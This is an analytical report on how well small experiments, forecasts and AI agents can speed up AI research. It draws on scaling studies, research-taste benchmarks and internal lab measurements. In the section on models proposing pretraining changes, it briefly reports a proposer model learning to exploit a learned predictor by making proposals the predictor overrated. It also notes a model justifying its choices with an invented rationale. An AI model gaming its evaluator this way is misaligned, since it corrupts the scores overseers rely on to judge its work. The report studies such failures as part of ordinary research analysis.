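where a measures how well the data points the model in the right direction and b measures how much the loss curves upward along the way. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and b = 2, and another has a = 1.2 and b = 5. At a learning rate of 0.01, the second dataset lowers the loss more, by 0.0115 instead of 0.0098. At 0.1, the first does, by 0.08 instead of 0.07.

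The b term hardly matters at a very low learning rate, so Wang and colleagues suggest training the small model at 0.00001 instead of the usual 0.0003. The small model learns very little this way, but the team needs only its ranking of the datasets. Across 23 datasets, the correlation between that ranking and the ranking from a separately tuned 1-billion-parameter model rose above 0.95, where 1 means the same order.

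The 80% in DataDecide comes from an easier test in one respect, because DataDecide used the same settings for every dataset at a given model size, including the largest. Both studies stop at 1 billion parameters, so neither measures how often experiments on a small model lead to the right choice of data for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Predicting reinforcement learning from its early part

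Reinforcement learning has a different kind of curve. The score is often the share of problems the model solves, which can't exceed 100%, and it typically rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe it with the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling the score approaches, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B is how steeply the curve rises.

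The recipe that leads early may have the lower ceiling. As an illustration, take two recipes that both start at 0.20 and have B = 1.5. The first has a ceiling of 0.55 and reaches half its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.61 and takes 5,000:

| GPU-hours | Score with the first recipe | Score with the second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
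| 50,000 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Khatri and colleagues found that training on fewer problems at a time, or limiting the model to shorter answers, gave faster early progress but a lower ceiling. By estimating the ceiling (A) and the speed of progress toward it (B) from the early part of a run, a team can avoid choosing a recipe just because it is ahead when the run stops.

The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare such choices on models learning to solve mathematics problems, and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. To test their predictions, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued to 45,000. In both cases, the later scores closely followed the prediction.

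Stopping where these fits ended would have saved half of the first run and almost two-thirds of the second. The estimated ceiling still has an error of about 0.02, based on three runs of the same recipe, so a team with one run of each recipe can't reliably tell a ceiling of 0.60 from one of 0.61.

Predicting the second half of a run is also easy if the curve has already flattened. In the table, the second recipe gains less than 0.01 between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, so a guess of no change would be nearly right. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most reinforcement learning runs end long before their curves flatten. It found that predictions in mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the computation, but those in coding and planning varied more because training was noisier.

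The score also may not measure what the team wants. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, some small-batch runs kept improving on held-out problems from the training set after they had stopped improving on other benchmarks. Even a perfect prediction of the held-out score would not have shown that progress on the other benchmarks had stopped.

### Gains that grow, shrink or reverse with scale

König and colleagues stress that small experiments alone can't establish whether a result carries over to a larger model. A scaling law may fit every small model perfectly and still fail at the next size, so a team has to test at least some of its predictions on larger models. Small models can't be used to study an ability that appears only above a certain size.

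Small tests may be worst at identifying the most valuable ideas. METR cites a 2025 analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer and Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data. Suppose a change makes training 1.05 times as efficient in a small test, and this ratio grows by a fifth with every tenfold increase in computation. At 10,000 times the computation, training would be about 2.2 times as efficient. But a team might drop the idea after the small test because a 5% gain is within the noise.

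The Muon optimizer is the clearest case of an idea that began in a tiny experiment and reached very large models. It rebalances each update to a matrix of parameters so that a few directions don't dominate the update. Muon first appeared in the third record of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR classifies it as a breakthrough, and the third record as the only one of the first 20 whose main idea originated in the contest. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both large Chinese models, were later trained with it.

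Kimi K2 has about 8,000 times as many parameters as the speedrun model, or about 260 times as many counting only those active at a time. The speedrun contest began in May 2024 and had reached its 20th record by January 2025. Kimi K2's technical report appeared that July, so about 6 to 14 months passed between a test of less than an hour and a public result at the largest scale.

Kimi K2's success shows that Muon works in a model of that size. Measuring how much Muon helped would have required the developers to train the same model again with another optimizer. Muon is also the one idea among 77 records that became famous, so its success isn't enough to calculate a success rate for small tests. METR expects that tricks which help only small models won't transfer.

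The size of a small test also changes over time. Lee estimated in December 2025 that Microsoft's data center in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs as large as GPT-4's every month. A run of that size once produced the world's leading model and can now serve as an experiment. But the models that companies want to predict have grown too, so a GPT-4-sized test may still be much smaller than they are.

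### Are small tests reliable for changes that agents propose?

Agents can produce far more ideas than anyone can test at full scale, so they depend heavily on small tests. They can also forget the limits of those tests. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) followed an agent that designed image classifiers. The agent started with a 5.8-million-parameter model and 10 types of image, then moved to a 22-million-parameter model and 100 types.

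Turning off mixup, a method that blends training images together, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the first phase, but turning it on raised accuracy by 0.77 points in the second. The agent had carried its old settings over and retested them only after a person prompted it. The paper suggests recording the conditions under which each finding held and automatically retesting the most important findings when those conditions change. The number of image types changed along with the model's size, so size may not have caused the reversal.

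Anthropic's automated researchers had a similar problem when one of their best methods brought no clear gain on a production model. In both cases, the agents' small experiments gave correct results about the small models.

Researchers can also ask a language model to predict how an experiment will turn out. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas that language models had proposed for eight data science competitions. They implemented the ideas, trained the resulting models, and asked five language models to predict each change in score from the code.

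Claude Opus 5.5 made the best predictions. It was right about whether the score would go up or down for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea with the highest prediction gives about 70% (√R²) of the gain from the best idea. All five models underestimated large changes. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Claude Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help researchers decide which experiments to run first but can't replace running them.

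*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such predictions to train a model to propose better pretraining changes. Testing one change on a 486-million-parameter model takes about 45 GPU-hours, or less than 6 hours on eight GPUs. Testing every proposal during reinforcement learning, with 100 updates and 256 proposals per update, would require 25,600 tests and cost more than $16 million. It would take more than three weeks even with 2,048 GPUs, enough to run each update's tests at the same time.

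One language model proposed experiments, and a second predicted the gain from each proposal after reading the results of 100 real experiments. As training went on, the first model learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated. With only the original 100 results, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than random guessing would. The researchers fixed this by regularly running some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains and giving the predictor the real results.

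Lin, Wang and colleagues then tested the trained model's proposals in real training runs on tasks it hadn't seen. For ordinary language models, its proposals lowered the loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.007 for those from GPT-6-sol, a much stronger general model. About 39% of the trained model's proposals still made the loss worse. The researchers measured all these gains on the small models the changes were proposed for, so a developer would still have to check whether the gains carry over to a large model.

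## Why do research directions take years to judge, and can they be judged sooner?

A finished pretraining run shows whether one recipe worked, but a research direction covers many possible recipes, most of which don't exist yet when the work begins. A few early results can therefore make a direction look better or worse than it is. Even the directions that are now standard took from a few years to several decades to become standard.

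### How long three directions took

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a gating network that picks a few of them for each input. The model can therefore be very large without using all its parameters at once. Kimi K2, for example, uses about 3% of its parameters for each token.

The idea dates from 1991. In January 2017, *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) put up to thousands of experts inside an LSTM, then the leading kind of language model. The large model that needed the least computation trained in 15 hours on 16 GPUs. It slightly beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the data, with about 6% of the computation.

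Four years later, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) wrote in *Switch Transformers* that complexity, communication costs and unstable training were still holding the method back. They simplified it and trained models with up to a trillion parameters. By December 2025, more than 60% of that year's open model releases used mixture-of-experts, according to NVIDIA. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* reports that every major frontier model with downloadable parameters released in 2025 and 2026 uses the method.

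The wait was 34 years from the first paper in 1991, or almost nine from the 15-hour experiment in 2017. Either starting point is reasonable because the 2017 version was partly a new idea. It used the experts as one kind of layer in a larger network, while in 1991 they made up the whole model.

Deep neural networks were outside the mainstream of AI research for decades. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust a network's parameters, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, which relies on explicit facts and rules. By 1989, researchers were using backpropagation to train convolutional networks, a design for recognizing images. Neural networks won wide acceptance only after deeper ones made large gains on ImageNet, an image recognition test, in 2011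 and 2012.

The Transformer spread much faster. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and by 2020 the largest language models used it. All current frontier models do, according to Anthropic. The Transformer relies on attention, which weights the parts of a model's input by how much they matter at each step. Researchers had begun using attention for translation in 2014.

The original Transformer set a translation record after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. That showed that the design was good at translation, but no experiment at the time could show that it would also work in general-purpose models hundreds of times larger.

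### The hardware lottery

Research directions can take years to judge partly because an idea may need hardware that doesn't exist yet. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks, the main example, consist largely of matrix multiplications, which need a lot of data at once, but the processors of the time fetched data through a single narrow channel. Researchers had already argued in the early 1980s that neural networks needed hardware that could do many calculations in parallel. But most of the specialized machines that companies and universities then built were better suited to symbolic AI, and chips designed for neural networks cost too much to keep improving.

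The solution was the GPU, which manufacturers had developed for video game graphics. In the 2000s, researchers started training neural networks on GPUs. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. A chip also makes commercial sense only if people will use it for more than three years, so manufacturers prefer to design for methods that have already succeeded. This makes other methods harder to test. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, which are optimized for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware designed for Transformers could hold back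 text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers start developing algorithms for chips before the chips are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to make them. A team could use slow simulations or small models for this, though it would still have to guess whether the results will hold at a useful size.

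It is hard to say how much of any delay the hardware caused because, as Hooker acknowledges, nobody can rerun history with different chips. Mixture-of-experts also ran poorly on GPUs, which are much better at arithmetic than at choosing between branches of a program, but Shazeer and colleagues solved this on ordinary GPUs by changing the method.

### When a good idea fails

An early test of mixture-of-experts could easily fail because each expert received too few examples. GPUs work efficiently only on large batches, but if a model has n experts and sends each of b examples to k of them, each expert gets only about kb/n examples. With 1,024 examples, 256 experts and 4 experts per example, that is about 16. Shazeer and colleagues solved this problem by keeping one shared copy of each expert and combining the examples from all their GPUs. With 32 GPUs that each process 1,024 examples, each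 expert would get about 512.

The gating network also tended to keep choosing the same few experts. Those experts got more training and improved, so the network chose them even more often. The researchers added a penalty for uneven use. Without it, a team might find that most of its experts went unused and conclude that having many experts doesn't help.

A failed test is weak evidence against an idea when many other things have to go right. Suppose a team thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being good, and a good idea succeeds only if five independent conditions hold, each with a probability of 60%. A good idea then succeeds only 8% of the time, and a failure lowers the team's estimate from 50% to 48%. If a good idea would instead succeed 90% of the time, a failure would lower the estimate to 9%.

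Agents could help by implementing the same idea in many ways. In this example, if 20 independent attempts all failed, the estimate would fall to about 17%. But attempts that use the same hardware aren't independent. If the idea needs a chip or a dataset that doesn't exist, they will all fail for the same reason.

For small changes, the implementation may not matter much. Bansal and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implement the same 66 ideas for data science competitions. In 58 cases, the two results differed by no more than a quarter of the typical spread for that task, and 25 were identical. Each idea was a single change, and each run had to finish within 15 minutes. When an idea left choices open, such as which extra data to use, the two models effectively ran different experiments, and a new architecture leaves far more choices open.

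### Which decision deserves the credit?

Success can also be hard to attribute to a particular choice. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual modern mixture-of-experts design as a combination of about seven choices, including how to assign tokens to experts, how small to make the experts, whether some experts should process every token, how to balance the load and where to place the experts on the hardware. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 share most of this design but differ in some of the choices. They also come from different companies and were trained on different data, so comparing their scores can't establish how much any one choice helped.

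Seven choices with two options each would give 128 combinations. Testing them all with 30-day runs, one at a time, would take more than ten years. Statisticians can estimate the seven separate effects from as few as eight carefully chosen runs, which would take eight months, but only if the effects add up, and they often don't. For example, *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of the Muon optimizer that mostly helped in recipes that used other optimizers but made a model worse when its recipe already used Muon.

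A research direction therefore rarely gets a single clear verdict. Other teams adopt it, combine it with their own changes and keep it if the resulting models do well.

### Predicting which idea will work

If the results of an experiment are slow to arrive, a good prediction could partly replace them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model to choose the better of two research ideas. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, did the same with a much smaller model. The table compares their results with those of two studies that asked models to predict the effect of a change:

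| Study | What the model predicts | Best result | People on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two methods wins on more benchmarks | 77% correct, or 64.4% on 45 language pairs | 48.9% on the 45 pairs |
| Mule and colleagues | Which of two methods scores higher on one leaderboard | 77.1% correct | Not tested |
| Bansal and colleagues | Whether a change raises or lowers a score | 82% correct | Not tested |
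| Wang and colleagues | How changes to a training recipe rank | Rank correlation of 0.77 | Not tested |

Wen and colleagues took pairs of methods from conference papers and removed the results from the descriptions. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. The training made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.1 scored only about 52%.

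The researchers asked the model about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. Guessing separately each time would score 25%, while making one random choice per pair and keeping it would score 50%. Their description of 52% as no better than guessing is therefore accurate only for the second kind of guessing.

For the human comparison, five experts voted on each of 45 pairs, after about nine minutes' work each. The experts got 22 right and the model got 29. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen afterward, would have raised the experts' score to 27. With only 45 pairs, the model's advantage can't be measured precisely.

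Published papers may also make the task easier, because researchers usually don't publish ideas that fail. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the model on 33 unpublished ideas for prompting language models. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The model correctly predicted how 21 of the ideas (63.6%) would compare with their baselines. Random guesses would do at least this well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

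Mule and colleagues trained a model with only 8 billion parameters that beat GPT-5's 61.1% on language benchmarks. On other subjects, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it fell to 46%, about the same as GPT-5. The scoring was just as strict there, so 46% is still better than separate guesses. In one training version, the model learned to justify its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates.

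For ranking changes, past experiments on the same system helped more than a better model. Wang and colleagues collected 2,653 results from nine research settings, which had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours to produce. Giving Claude Opus 5 past results from the same setting raised its average rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models with past results ranked changes better than the strongest model without them. Results from other settings also helped, but less.

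A team that can test only 3 of 16 proposals may miss the best one. Using past results from the same setting to choose which to test reduces the gain it misses out on by an average of 58%. But these predictions are about well-defined changes that a team can test in hours or days. For one small language model, Wang and colleagues had 480 results, each of which took about 18 GPU-hours. No one has that many results for decisions such as whether to work on neural networks or symbolic AI.

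Learning from past results could strengthen the hardware lottery. A model trained on the AI research of the 1980s would have learned that neural networks usually do worse than other methods, which was true on the computers of the time. Similarly, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) lists studies that ask language models what a research community will work on next, but a model can predict this correctly even if the community is making a mistake.

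### Anthropic's test of the next step

Anthropic has tested a decision closer to everyday research judgment, namely what to do next on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on such problems, and found 129 moments where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed different Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

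The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. Every model faced the same 129 moments, so the rise isn't due to easier questions. With this sample size, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

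Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had done poorly, so the results don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every decision were like those in one set or the other, at least 68% would have to be like the first set for the judge to prefer the model more than half the time. Most real decisions probably fall between the two.

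The second set also shows that the judge doesn't simply prefer anything written by Claude. But in both sets the judge is shown how the session ended, which can bias its verdicts. The researcher's choice turns out badly in one set and well in the other, while nobody carries out the model's suggestion, so a suggestion that sounds better than a known detour might have led to a longer detour.

The benefits of these decisions also appear within a single session. Choosing a good next step in debugging may be a different skill from choosing a research direction that will prove useful in five years.

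### Measuring research taste

Researchers often call this kind of judgment research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests the last two. In the benchmark, a model or a human expert decides which experiments to run on eight machine learning problems, and the same coding agent runs them in either case. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one GPU.

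One measure of research taste is the GPU time needed to reach a given score. If experts need 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) compared with the best expert attempt on each problem, and it cost about a thirtieth as much. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

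Jaffe and Sherburn's other results are less favorable to the models. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. When the scoring rule was hidden on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. Hiding the rule makes the test closer to judging research directions, which don't come with a scoring rule, but the experts Opus 5.0 was compared with had seen the rule.

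The researchers also classified 540 of the models' final solutions by how original they were. None contained a major component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. The human solutions didn't either, so forty GPU-hours may be too little for anyone to invent and develop something fundamentally new.

### How much do major ideas matter?

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even without good research taste. In its view, major ideas such as the Transformer and mixture-of-experts arrive years apart, and most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. Even if people keep choosing the directions, each person can oversee much more work. Anthropic also thinks that research taste may be another skill that models lack at first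 and later acquire.

Anthropic itself raises the objection that choosing what to work on may matter most, because the direction determines how much each improvement is worth. Suppose a team normally makes 10 improvements a year, each worth 1%. With AI, it makes 30 and gains about 35% a year. A team without AI would gain almost as much from 10 improvements in a direction where each is worth 3%. The incremental work still matters, since a team that made 30 improvements worth 3% each would gain 143%.

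The history of mixture-of-experts offers evidence both for and against the idea that research directions can be judged sooner. Much of the progress after 1991 came from fixing specific problems with batches, load balancing and communication, and AI agents might now fix such problems much faster. But people had to keep working on the idea through years of disappointing results, while many other ideas looked at least as promising. Symbolic AI also had decades of incremental work, and doing that work ten times faster wouldn't have produced today's language models unless it had led researchers to change direction.

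The size of the largest gains supports the objection. Gundlach and colleagues traced the biggest gains in training efficiency to ideas like the Transformer. Counting improvements would make these ideas look rare and unimportant, even if much later work depended on them.

Faster incremental work could also help researchers choose directions. If agents can fix within weeks the ordinary problems that come with a new idea, a team can give more ideas a fair test before dropping them. This would shorten the part of the delay that comes from poor implementations, but the team might still have to wait for hardware or larger models.

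### Too few outcomes to learn from

It will be hard to find out whether AI systems have become good at choosing research directions. It takes about 100 forecasts to show with reasonable confidence that a forecaster who is right 64% of the time does better than chance. Collecting that many outcomes would take ten years if the field settled ten major questions a year, and a century if it settled one. Training a model on such outcomes would probably require far more of them.

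Researchers can instead test models on past directions, but a current model already knows that neural networks and Transformers succeeded. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that most tests of research judgment use past research, for example by checking whether a model's ideas resemble papers that later became influential. A model with older training data would give a fairer test but might be too weak to do well. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in 2021, on the same pairs as GPT-4.1, it reached only 53.7% accuracy. They suspect that both its weaker reasoning and its outdated knowledge of AI research held it back.

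The record of past directions is also incomplete. Neural networks succeeded because some people kept working on them until the hardware improved. If everyone abandoned a direction, there may be no way to tell whether the idea was bad or just too early.

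## Are the steps that are quickest to check automated first?

If the time it takes to check a decision determines what AI can automate, agents should take over work on kernels first, then short training runs, then pretraining decisions, and finally research directions. The benchmarks in the earlier sections roughly follow this order, but they aren't a fair test of it, because benchmark designers usually pick tasks that a program can score quickly. Public benchmarks also can't show how much AI systems speed up AI development, as Anthropic points out. The better evidence comes from inside AI companies.

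It is plausible that the steps quickest to check are automated first, partly because a quick, objective check makes a task easy to use in reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on several measures around the time the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in 2024, but may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

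### What OpenAI's researchers ask agents to do

In September 2026, OpenAI described how its researchers use coding agents. It sorted the tokens the agents produced into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research, which are deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments and hardware, analyzing results, and communicating them. In January, the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with especially clear growth in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the tokens.

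This pattern seems to follow how long each step takes to check, since code can run within minutes and a plan may take months to prove right. But planning may also account for few tokens because it takes few words. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 tokens of advice on which experiment to run, then 500,000 tokens to write the code, run it and fix errors. Planning makes up 0.4% of its output, even if the advice determined everything that followed. Token counts also depend on what researchers ask agents to do. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and a company might prefer to leave those decisions to people even if an agent could make them well.

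The drop in requests for technical support is better evidence that agents have replaced some human work. Researchers now post less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for help, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. This fits well with the steps that are quickest to check being automated first, because a researcher can often tell quickly whether a repair worked by seeing whether the experiment runs again.

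### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI published a second report on November 18, 2026, which estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks without human help. The table combines figures from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Task | Period | Success without human help |
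|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

For the earlier estimates, described in the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether the coding agents had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI counted only tasks whose true outcome it could find, and it excluded uncertain judgments. It updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' success rates aren't directly comparable.

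If the November estimates also leave out uncertain outcomes, this is a serious problem for testing the ordering, because the tasks that take longest to check are the most likely to have no known outcome yet. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and OpenAI knows that 30 succeeded and 30 failed. The reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 70%, depending on the other 40 tasks.

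Success also means that the agent did what the researcher asked, which may be much quicker to check than whether the request was a good research decision. If a researcher asks for a hyperparameter sweep and the agent runs it correctly, that counts as a success even if every setting makes the model worse. An agent can therefore have a high success rate on a project that later turns out to be a waste of time.

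Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. This is misleading because the other 25% includes only tasks that agents completed without help. In the September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. If the same were true of the complex inference coding tasks, agents would have completed more than half of them, counting those where people helped.

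### Monitoring a run and serving a model

The results for monitoring and serving seem to reverse the predicted order. Agents do well at monitoring training runs, even though a run can take months. Without help, they do badly at writing serving code, which lets users send requests to a finished model and can be tested fairly quickly.

Monitoring fits the ordering better if we consider what the agent has to decide. It has to notice, for example, that the loss has jumped or that a GPU has stopped responding, and a person can often confirm either within minutes. An agent that looks at a 30-day run every 10 minutes makes 4,320 such checks, and none of them requires knowing whether the finished model will be good. A slow step can therefore contain many decisions that are quick to check, which agents can take over while people still decide what to train.

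The 79% figure may also make monitoring look easier than it is. If 20% of sessions contain a fault, an agent that never reports one is right 80% of the time. Some faults stay hidden, too. SmolLM3's loss curve looked fine for about 1 trillion tokens while its GPUs were using the same random numbers, so an agent that reported no problem during that time would have seemed correct.

Serving code is harder to reconcile with the ordering. A programmer can compile it, compare its answers with those of the old code and measure its speed within minutes or hours. Agents are already good at writing kernels, which are part of the same software. But an agent that writes a kernel usually works on one small program and is given a trusted version to compare it with and a finished test harness. Serving software has to handle many requests at once, share memory among them and recover when a machine fails.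 Some faults appear only under heavy traffic or after days of use, so checking that the code is ready for users takes much longer than checking that its answers are right.

This explanation may be right, but explanations like it can make the ordering impossible to disprove. Almost any task involves both quick and slow checks, so the ordering will fit every result if we pick a quick check whenever agents do well and a slow one whenever they do badly. A fair test has to assign a checking delay to each kind of task before looking at the success rates.

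Agents have also contributed to steps that are slow to check, which the ordering would put last. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticized the agents' research judgment and credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But they said Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI. Claude's suggestions for next steps in research sessions also improved in Anthropic's comparison. Helping to think of a pretraining change is a smaller role than deciding to commit a large run to it, but if the ordering were strict, agents would master serving code before doing either.

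### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies measure how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the companies allocate compute. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

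This is a much higher standard than writing the code. Claude was already writing 80% of Anthropic's code earlier in the year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The repair was quick to test, so the example fits the idea that the steps quickest to check are automated first. It also shows that people can keep the final decision even when they have a test result.

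The self-ratings could be too generous, but a small bias couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. Weighting steps by working time is a bigger problem for testing the order of automation. A choice of research direction may take years to check but very little working time to make. If researchers spend 2% of their time on such choices, Claude could lead 98% of the work without making any of them. The 26% therefore measures how far automation has gone, but not whether the steps that are quickest to check were automated first.

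METR's outside assessment of Anthropic gives some information about the slower steps. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI mainly helps researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

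This is what we would expect if the steps that are quickest to check are automated first and those parts are slow to check. But they are probably also expensive, which would give Anthropic another reason to keep people in charge of them. Outsiders can't examine this much further because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

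### Open-ended research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research questions with no score to optimize. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. One author from each paper graded the agent's work like a conference submission. These graders knew the subject well because their teams had spent months on the same questions.

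One question was about the structure of the personas that language models can adopt, and how well people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect that new data differ from earlier data, for models that make predictions from tables. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on it, credit for GPUs, access to the web, and five days, later extended to six. The agents could also get comments from AI reviewers. The graders gave these scores:

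| Criterion | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did almost all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the agent software, which the researchers patched. Yet 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed before the experiment had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

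The agents did much worse at deciding what to try and when to stop. The one working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Both tested their ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated, so a negative result was weak evidence. If a test misses a real effect 70% of the time, it will reject three good ideas in a row about a third of the time.

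Slow experiments don't explain these failures well. The persona agent's last major experiment took nine hours, and both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Long before the deadline, the AI reviewers had also pointed out many of the flaws that the graders later found. In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer.

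But the AI reviews may not have been trustworthy. Kirgis and colleagues point out that because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers recognized bad work or would have rejected any paper. The first clearly trustworthy verdict came from the human graders after the agents had finished, so in that sense the agents had only one round, which took six days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models might do better. On Prime Intellect's small training task, for example, Claude Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap to the human record as Opus 4.8 did.

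### What else could explain the pattern?

Short tasks are often quick to check, so if shorter tasks are automated first, it could look as if tasks are automated in order of how quickly they can be checked. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of 2-to-4-hour tasks and 35% of 4-to-8-hour tasks, a difference of 11 percentage points. The difference between monitoring and serving code was 54 points. Task length could explain such a large difference only if serving tasks typically took a person far longer than monitoring tasks.

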